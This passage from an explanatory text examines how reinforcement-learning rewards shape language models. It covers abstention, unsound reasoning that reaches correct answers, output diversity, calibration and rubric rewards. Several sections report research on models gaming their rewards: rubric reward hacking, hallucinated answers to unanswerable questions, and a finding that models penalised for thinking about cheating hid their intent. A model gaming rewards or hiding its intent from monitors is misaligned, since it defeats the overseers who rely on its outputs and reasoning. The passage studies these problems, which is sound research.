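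By the covariance rule, a trait that is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones will still become more common. Reflection seems to have increased this way. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest the model is rechecking its work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

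Other abilities hardly developed, because nothing in the training rewarded them. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions about format, compared with 86.1 for DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0. R1-Zero started from a base model that had never been tuned for these skills, so the low scores don't mean it lost them. After its reasoning, it also gave only the final answer, which was all the rules required, with no explanation for the reader.

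The choice of problems further limits which behaviours the reward trains. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to check, so the model was never rewarded for proving anything.

### Mixed languages and unreadable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes switched between languages, and DeepSeek describes some of its models' output as chaotic and difficult to read. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing comes from the base model's Chinese and English training text. That would explain why the model could mix languages, but not why mixing would increase during training.

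In an experiment on a smaller model of 7 billion parameters, the language of the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning when there was no reward for language. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same with and without the new reward, while scores on a programming benchmark fell slightly. DeepSeek used the reward for R1 despite this drop because people find the output more readable.

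The lower programming score has at least two possible explanations. Mixed-language answers may have been correct slightly more often, which would also explain why mixing increased. Or the second reward may have weakened the push towards correct answers, as the thumbs signal may have done with OpenAI's primary reward. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or show how much performance the full-size model lost.

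DeepSeek used demonstrations to fix most of the other problems. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in the language of the question. Human annotators helped set the style and checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The rewritten reasoning used "I", which DeepSeek thinks users find more engaging, although it warns that this may lead them to trust the model too much.

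The first version fine-tuned on these demonstrations scored 71.7 on IF-Eval, but its AIME score dropped to 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of demonstrations. After further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, R1 was better at both formatting and mathematics, scoring 83.3 on IF-Eval and 79.8% on AIME.

All the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, so the language reward never applied to other languages. DeepSeek notes that R1 may reason and reply in English when someone writes in a third language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on demonstrations from R1's development. On mathematics questions in eight languages, the model consistently kept to the question's language in English and Chinese, but did not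 do so consistently in others, including Arabic, French and Swahili.

### Questions that have no answer

Every problem in a training set like DeepSeek's has a correct answer, so a model never earns a reward for pointing out that a question cannot be answered. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how such training affects this behaviour in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

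They then asked the trained models questions that have no answer. On 600 unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets. One question was about a set of consecutive integers, with the starting number removed. A model rewarded only for correct answers assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

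The refusal rate counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the required format. A response that pointed out the missing information in other words would count as a failure, so the figures may understate how often the models detected a problem.

Other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond these four models, though not to every kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured abstention after each stage of training in the Tülu models and found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced it. As accuracy improved, abstention got worse on questions about events after the model's training data ended, but better on underspecified mathematics problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models abstained less well than the instruction-tuned models they were trained from, and reasoned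 for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Some of these models learned to reason from demonstrations, so the reward alone may not explain the gap.

The models may still recognise unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway. If so, training changes how the models respond to these questions more than whether they can recognise them.

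### Why "I don't know" always loses

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under this scoring abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, because at least one definite answer has some chance of being correct. Many benchmarks use the same scoring, including GPQA and SWE-bench according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a developer who relies on them will not notice that the model has stopped abstaining.

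GRPO gives the same result. An abstention gets the same advantage as an error, which is negative if any answer in the group is correct and zero if none is. Training can therefore lower the probability of abstaining but never directly raises it, even on problems the model cannot solve.

### Adding unanswerable questions to the training

Shi and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward of 0 or 1 but includes questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact or making it ambiguous, and replaced 10% of the training problems with these.

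| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

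The first figure in each cell is from ordinary training and the second is from training with the 10% mix. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 harder competition problems, which the researchers ran eight times.

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems. The smallest one hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, and then its average refusal rate rose from about 15% to 90%. With fewer unanswerable problems, it may rarely have produced a refusal for the reward to reinforce. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

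Shi and colleagues take the improvement on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mainly mathematical. A model that refused almost every question outside mathematics would get the same high score on the factual test. Ruling this out would require testing the models on answerable factual questions.

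Some of the altered problems were still answerable. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes to be correct. Rewarding refusals on the remaining 13% could have taught the models to refuse questions they should have answered.

### Giving abstention a score of its own

Another approach is to score an abstention higher than an error. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess that is correct with probability p then scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining only if p is above 50%. With a reward of 0 or 1, the abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero during training, but with the three-way reward it stayed at a meaningful level.

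The size of the penalty sets how sure a model should be before it answers. If an error loses k points, guessing raises the expected reward only when p, the probability of being right, is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. The penalty therefore builds the developer's view of how bad errors are into the reward, but the model still has to be calibrated well enough to judge p.

The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which are common early in training when the model solves few problems. If 4 of 16 answers are abstentions and the rest are wrong, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give each of 4 correct answers if the other 12 were wrong. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage is the same whether an abstention scores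 1 point more than an error or 0.01 points more. The policy may then learn to abstain on everything before it has found any correct answers. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

This argument applies to groups without a correct answer, so the model's initial ability matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Larger models usually solve more problems at the start, so fewer of their groups would lack a correct answer and push them towards abstaining.

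### Right answers by invalid steps

Checking the final answer also does not test whether the reasoning is sound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that reach the correct answer by unsound steps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 200 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four people then examined the model's solutions to competition problems.

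The researchers sorted the flaws into six types. The most common was using an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In other solutions, the model tested a claim for a few numbers and declared it true for all of them, or made an error that happened not to affect the result. They called it a miracle step when the model jumped to the correct expression after steps that do not lead to it.

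To find out how a model could make such a jump, they had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems where it had made a miracle step and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

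An answer-only reward makes such shortcuts more common, as the formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows. Suppose a model solves a problem by a valid derivation 10% of the time, jumps to the correct answer 5% of the time, and is wrong the other 85%. At β = 0.5, training raises valid derivations to 38% and jumps to 19%. The derivations remain twice as common as the jumps because both earn the same reward.

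Mang and colleagues' alternative was to have a second model score the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and supplied the example scores on which the researchers trained the scoring model. They then trained the same base model with these scores in place of the answer check. (A later section covers rubrics in more detail.)

They compared the two policies on the 2024 AIME by giving each 1,024 attempts at every problem.

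| Measure | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one correct answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and solutions that used operations without checking their conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

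Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the reward and the test both depend on Gemini, an overlap that Lamparth and colleagues advise against. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with human experts' and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The experiment does not show that answer-only training made the reasoning worse than the base model's, because it compares models trained on two different rewards, not the same model before and after training.

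The problem also occurs in larger models, though less often. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that their own model had solved only by unsound reasoning. The solutions were unsound in 4 out of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 out of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 out of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. They chose problems that are easy to get right by accident, so these rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems.

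### Leaving the reasoning unrewarded on purpose

Some developers hide the reasoning text from graders so that training does not teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning, because penalising models for thinking about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and led them to hide their intent. DeepSeek's language reward and Mang's rubrics both put some pressure on the reasoning, although neither targets thoughts about cheating. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise the reasoning if users need a readable version, leaving the original text unrewarded.

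## Variety and calibration, which belong to many answers at once

Some properties exist only across many answers, so a reward that grades one answer at a time cannot depend on them, even if it grades the reasoning as well as the final answer. Variety, such as how much a model's jokes differ from one another, is one of these properties. Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, is another. Neither is a behavioural dimension as defined earlier, because neither can be computed from one prompt and one answer. Training still changes both because it changes the whole distribution of answers.

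### Variety before and after reinforcement learning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much variety a model's output loses in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward model. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured variety within each set of 16 by counting distinct word sequences, comparing meanings, and checking how often sentences contradicted or implied each other. Variety was much lower after reinforcement learning on the first two measures and about the same on the third.

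Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Picking the best of 16 summaries with the same reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss. Models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety. The researchers suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, work badly on long answers.

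### How a small lead removes the alternatives

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how variety can disappear. Suppose a model asked to name a fruit says apple 40% of the time, and pear and plum 30% each. The reward is 1.0 for apple and 0.9 for the other two.

| KL penalty | Apple | Pear | Plum | Effective number of fruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.97 |
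| β = 0.1 | 64% | 18% | 18% | 2.45 |
| β = 0.02 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.07 |
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is the mean of −log π over the model's answers. It gives the number of equally common fruits that would be just as unpredictable. At β = 0.02 the mean reward rises only from 0.94 to 0.999, but two of the three fruits almost disappear from the answers. Five rounds at β = 0.1, with the reference policy reset to the latest policy after each, would produce the same distribution.

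The reward term always favours moving more probability to apple, so only the KL penalty resists. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π‖π₀) = entropy of π + mean of log π₀ over the policy's answers

The entropy part favours spreading probability out, and the other part keeps it on answers that were plausible before training. An entropy bonus alone would also preserve variety, but it would favour nonsense as much as plausible answers.

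If all three fruits earned the same reward, the formula would leave them at 40%, 30% and 30%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why real training can still reduce variety in such cases. A network usually cannot represent the ideal policy, so training looks for the best one it can reach. Suppose one reachable policy gives varied answers, of which 99.0% are valid, and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy. Another always gives the same answer, is valid 99.9% of the time, and has a divergence of 3. The repetitive policy's reward is 0.009 higher and its penalty is 2β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below 0.0045. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 would be low enough in this example.

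Experiments give less support to the idea that a stronger penalty protects variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 1.0, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. They do not explain this, but one possible reason is that the formula describes an optimum, which their 750 training steps may not have reached. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger KL coefficient in GRPO delayed the collapse of long training runs but greatly reduced accuracy.

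### How alike the answers of different models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem across the industry. They collected about 26,000 real questions that have no single right answer, such as requests for slogans or stories. They had 25 leading models each answer 100 of these questions 50 times. They then turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

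Answers by the same model to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers by different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same question share a topic, a length and a register, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't account for all of their similarity.

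Schaeffer and colleagues also examined metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, which compared time to a river and to a weaver. In a larger set of Jiang's own data, 90.2% of answers used the river and 3.3% used weaving. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, and neither paper measures how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

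Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models track people's differing tastes. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six top-ranked reward models. The correlation dropped substantially on answers that people disagreed about, and on answers of similar quality. Part of the second drop is statistical, because any scorer correlates less well with ratings that barely vary. But the errors still matter in training, because the fruit example applies whenever people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one 0.1 higher.

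This sameness could also have causes other than preference training. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared training data as one possibility. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 models from Ai2's Olmo 3 family through their stages of training and tested them on 15 tasks. The same training method led to different losses of variety depending on the data used earlier.

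### When less variety is what people want

Peru has one capital, so variety in the answer could only add errors. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the less varied summaries from reinforcement learning above those from the supervised model. The reinforcement learning summaries also did better on news articles, which the model had not trained on. A person who asks for one fruit sees only one, so if people really prefer apple, giving it more often is an improvement.

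People can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts for metaphors, for example by telling models to write as a poet known for startling images. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, however, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

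This defence is weaker when tastes differ. If 55% of people prefer apple to pear and the reward model learns this exactly, a policy trained at β = 0.02 will almost never say pear, even though 45% of people prefer it. Sameness is also a problem when many people make the same request of the same model, since a motto is less useful if every competitor has it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised models may be better for story writing and for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

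### Rewards on a set of answers

A developer who wants to keep variety can compute part of the reward from several answers together. This is convenient in GRPO, which already samples answers in groups. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict a patient's next diagnoses, of which several may be correct. Its reward divides the credit for each correct diagnosis by the number of answers in the group that gave it.

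For a batch of 16 fruit answers with 10 apples, 3 pears and 3 plums, this rule would give each apple 0.10 and each pear or plum 0.30. Training would then favour the rarer fruits until the shares settled near 36% apples, 32% pears and 32% plums, in proportion to the original scores. The rule would also make an acceptable answer that hardly anybody wants more common, because it doesn't account for how common each answer was before training.

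Other methods add a bonus to the reward. In *SetPO* (2026), the bonus is the amount each answer adds to the variety of its group. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) gives correct solutions to optimisation problems more reward when they use an uncommon strategy. *SPIRAL* (2026) describes set reinforcement learning, in which a set of answers gets one reward and every answer shares the credit.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) avoids scoring a group of responses by having the model write several different answers in one response. An ordinary reward can then score the whole set, based on how many of the answers are correct.

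Whether a reward for variety increases it can depend on the measure. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems from a Qwen2.5 model before and after training with GRPO or R1-Zero-Div, a method that aims at varied solutions. On one measure, variety was 0.59 for the original model, 0.38 after GRPO and 0.99 after R1-Zero-Div. On a count of distinct word sequences, it was 0.45 for the original model, 0.29 after GRPO and 0.40 after R1-Zero-Div. Models can hack a reward for variety as they can a reward for any other trait, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, style, tone and names instead of wording.

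Training can increase variety without reducing accuracy. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that both improved during training on questions whose answers depend on a person's role. One reason may be that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, and a variety bonus makes their rewards differ. If all the answers are wrong, the bonus can only favour unusual mistakes, which helps if it leads the model to a correct answer later. A group reward depends only on one model's answers to one prompt, so it would not stop different companies' models from becoming alike.

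### How training damages calibration

The fruit example also shows how a model can become more accurate and worse calibrated at once. Suppose a model meets many similar questions with three plausible answers, of which the first is right 40% of the time and the others 30% each. The model starts out calibrated, giving the answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which again differ by 0.1. After training at β = 0.02, the model's accuracy rises from 34% to 40%, but it puts 99% on an answer that is right only 40% of the time.

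In the best-known early case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this finding and says that post-training generally worsens calibration, even when accuracy improves. GPT-4 was still better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers GPT-4 rated 96% likely to be correct, on average, were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

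Those figures use the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. A model can also state its confidence in words, but current models still do this badly on hard questions. *BAS* (2026) found calibration errors of typically 60 to 90% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for models including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence on other questions cut the error to low single digits. This correction depends on the new questions resembling those used to fit it.

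Supervised fine-tuning has less consistent effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 of them and better in 104.

### Scoring confidence one answer at a time

A calibrated model is wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, so one such error does not show that a model is badly calibrated. A developer can still train calibration one answer at a time by using a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

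Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it says 70%, the penalty is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. If it always says 100%, the average is 0.30, and if it says 50%, the average is 0.25. In general, for a true chance p,

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p. A single score can't show whether the model is calibrated, but over many answers, stating confidence honestly brings a higher average reward.

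*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model then does best by stating its true chance p of being right. This earns p² on average, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules don't have this second property. Under the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit some combinations of correctness and confidence rewards in practice.

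Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always know the answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
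|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model rewarded only for correctness, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% in both settings, as they would if it claimed near-certainty every time. The Brier term removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still 0.21, so the model had learned only part of a general skill. Training a separate model to predict whether each answer was correct gave errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but it requires running two models.

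Later work varies what the scoring rule applies to. *CALIBER* (2026) asks the model for its confidence both before and after reasoning. If 5 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 31% in all 16 attempts, while the target for the second is 100% if that attempt succeeded and 0% if it failed. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

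When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, it can be trained with a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that, on average, training on this reward follows the gradient of half the Brier score. If the correct option is already known, the paper recommends minimising the Brier score directly, because sampling answers only adds noise. *SanSi* (2026) compared this reward with ordinary supervised training and found modestly better calibration, with an error of 0.129 against 0.149 on questions close to the training data. Across three repeated runs, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than a percentage point.

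## Rubrics: what a longer list of criteria covers

Subtracting a Brier score from a reward makes it cover one more trait, while a rubric can add twenty or thirty at once. The rubric lists them as weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets.

Even a long list of criteria leaves things out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on rubrics in medicine and science, and the models' answers met more of the criteria after training. But when three stronger models judged the medical answers without a rubric, they rated the answers from after training lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance than those from before.

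### Turning a rubric into a reward

Researchers first used rubrics to test models. The benchmark HealthBench, for example, grades answers in 5,000 medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same kind of score as a training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate it as

reward = (weight of wanted criteria met + weight of unwanted criteria avoided) / total weight

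Suppose a user asks whether allergies can cause a cough and what to take for it. A rubric might give 5 points for explaining that they can, 5 for advising a doctor's visit if the cough lasts more than eight weeks, and 2 for naming an antihistamine. An answer that explains the link and names an antihistamine but never mentions a doctor earns 7 of the 12 points, a reward of 0.58.

When a rubric has one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the reward of 1 or 0 that trained R1-Zero on mathematics. Rubrics extend that method to questions without a single correct answer.

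Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a single overall rating from a language model. The best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, so the larger gain came on the test that more closely resembles the training reward.

### Separating a bad grader from an incomplete rubric

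A rubric score can rise without the answers getting better if the grader credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. To find the grader's errors, they had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade the same answers against the same rubrics. To find what the rubrics omit, they had those three models compare answers without a rubric.

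Four GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. The rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt and came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three judges rejected.

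| Grader in training | Field | Agreement with the judges before training | New credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the reward kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off. The reward also diverged from the HealthBench score, which rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 for the medical model, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as grader ended at 0.316.

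In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the grader accepted part of a requirement with several parts, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, with the three types in nearly the same proportions.

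Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the three judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. The judges matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. So the judges may sometimes have been wrong when they rejected credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given.

Because three extra judges are expensive, the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. The gap tracked the judges' scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). In the GPT-4o-mini runs, it stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the time the judges' scores peaked, though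 nothing in the training reward indicated a problem.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

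| Quality, judged without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Under each of the three judges, only completeness improved. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B as grader and by 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini.

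The size of these declines depends partly on the judges' instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. Judges with other instructions, or patients who wanted every possibility listed, might have been less harsh. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the answers and trained each model only once.

### Why faults are harder to list than contents

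To see what the rubrics rewarded, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts as presence criteria, which require an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, or absence criteria, which require it to avoid something, such as a false statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

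| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Presence: specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Absence: no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

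The model learned to add disclaimers faster than anything else, yet the judges' safety rating fell slightly. The small gain on "no false statements" conflicts with the lower rating for factual correctness, but these criteria have so little weight that scores on them are weak evidence about the answers as a whole.

Someone who knows the subject, or a model with a good reference answer, can usually predict the facts a good answer should include. Faults are harder to predict, because an answer can be misleading, bloated, off topic, overconfident or subtly false in many different ways. Many faults also appear only after training has started. In a later study, a model trained on medical rubrics answered the question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started answering again, several times over. Hardly anyone would think to write a criterion against that in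 advance.

Even when a rubric includes a fault, it may penalise it only once. Suppose a rubric gives 90 points for contents, 5 per criterion, and 10 points for making no false statements. If an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting another content criterion and a 10% chance of introducing a falsehood, it gains 1.5 points and loses at most 1 on average, so adding it raises the expected score. Once an answer contains one false statement, further ones don't lower its score. Before training, answers met the criteria for avoiding false statements only 36% of the time, so most had already lost the points for accuracy.

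The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When a checkpoint's answer to a given prompt met more presence criteria, it tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence criteria, so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not change the balance of the rubrics and retrain.

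### Listed criteria that give no signal

A rubric criterion also has no effect on training when all the sampled answers score the same on it, because GRPO subtracts their mean score. For example, four answers to the question about allergies and coughing might all explain the link, worth 5 points, and all omit the advice to see a doctor, also worth 5. If two of them name an antihistamine, worth 2, the scores are 7, 7, 5 and 5. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Only the antihistamine criterion affects training here.

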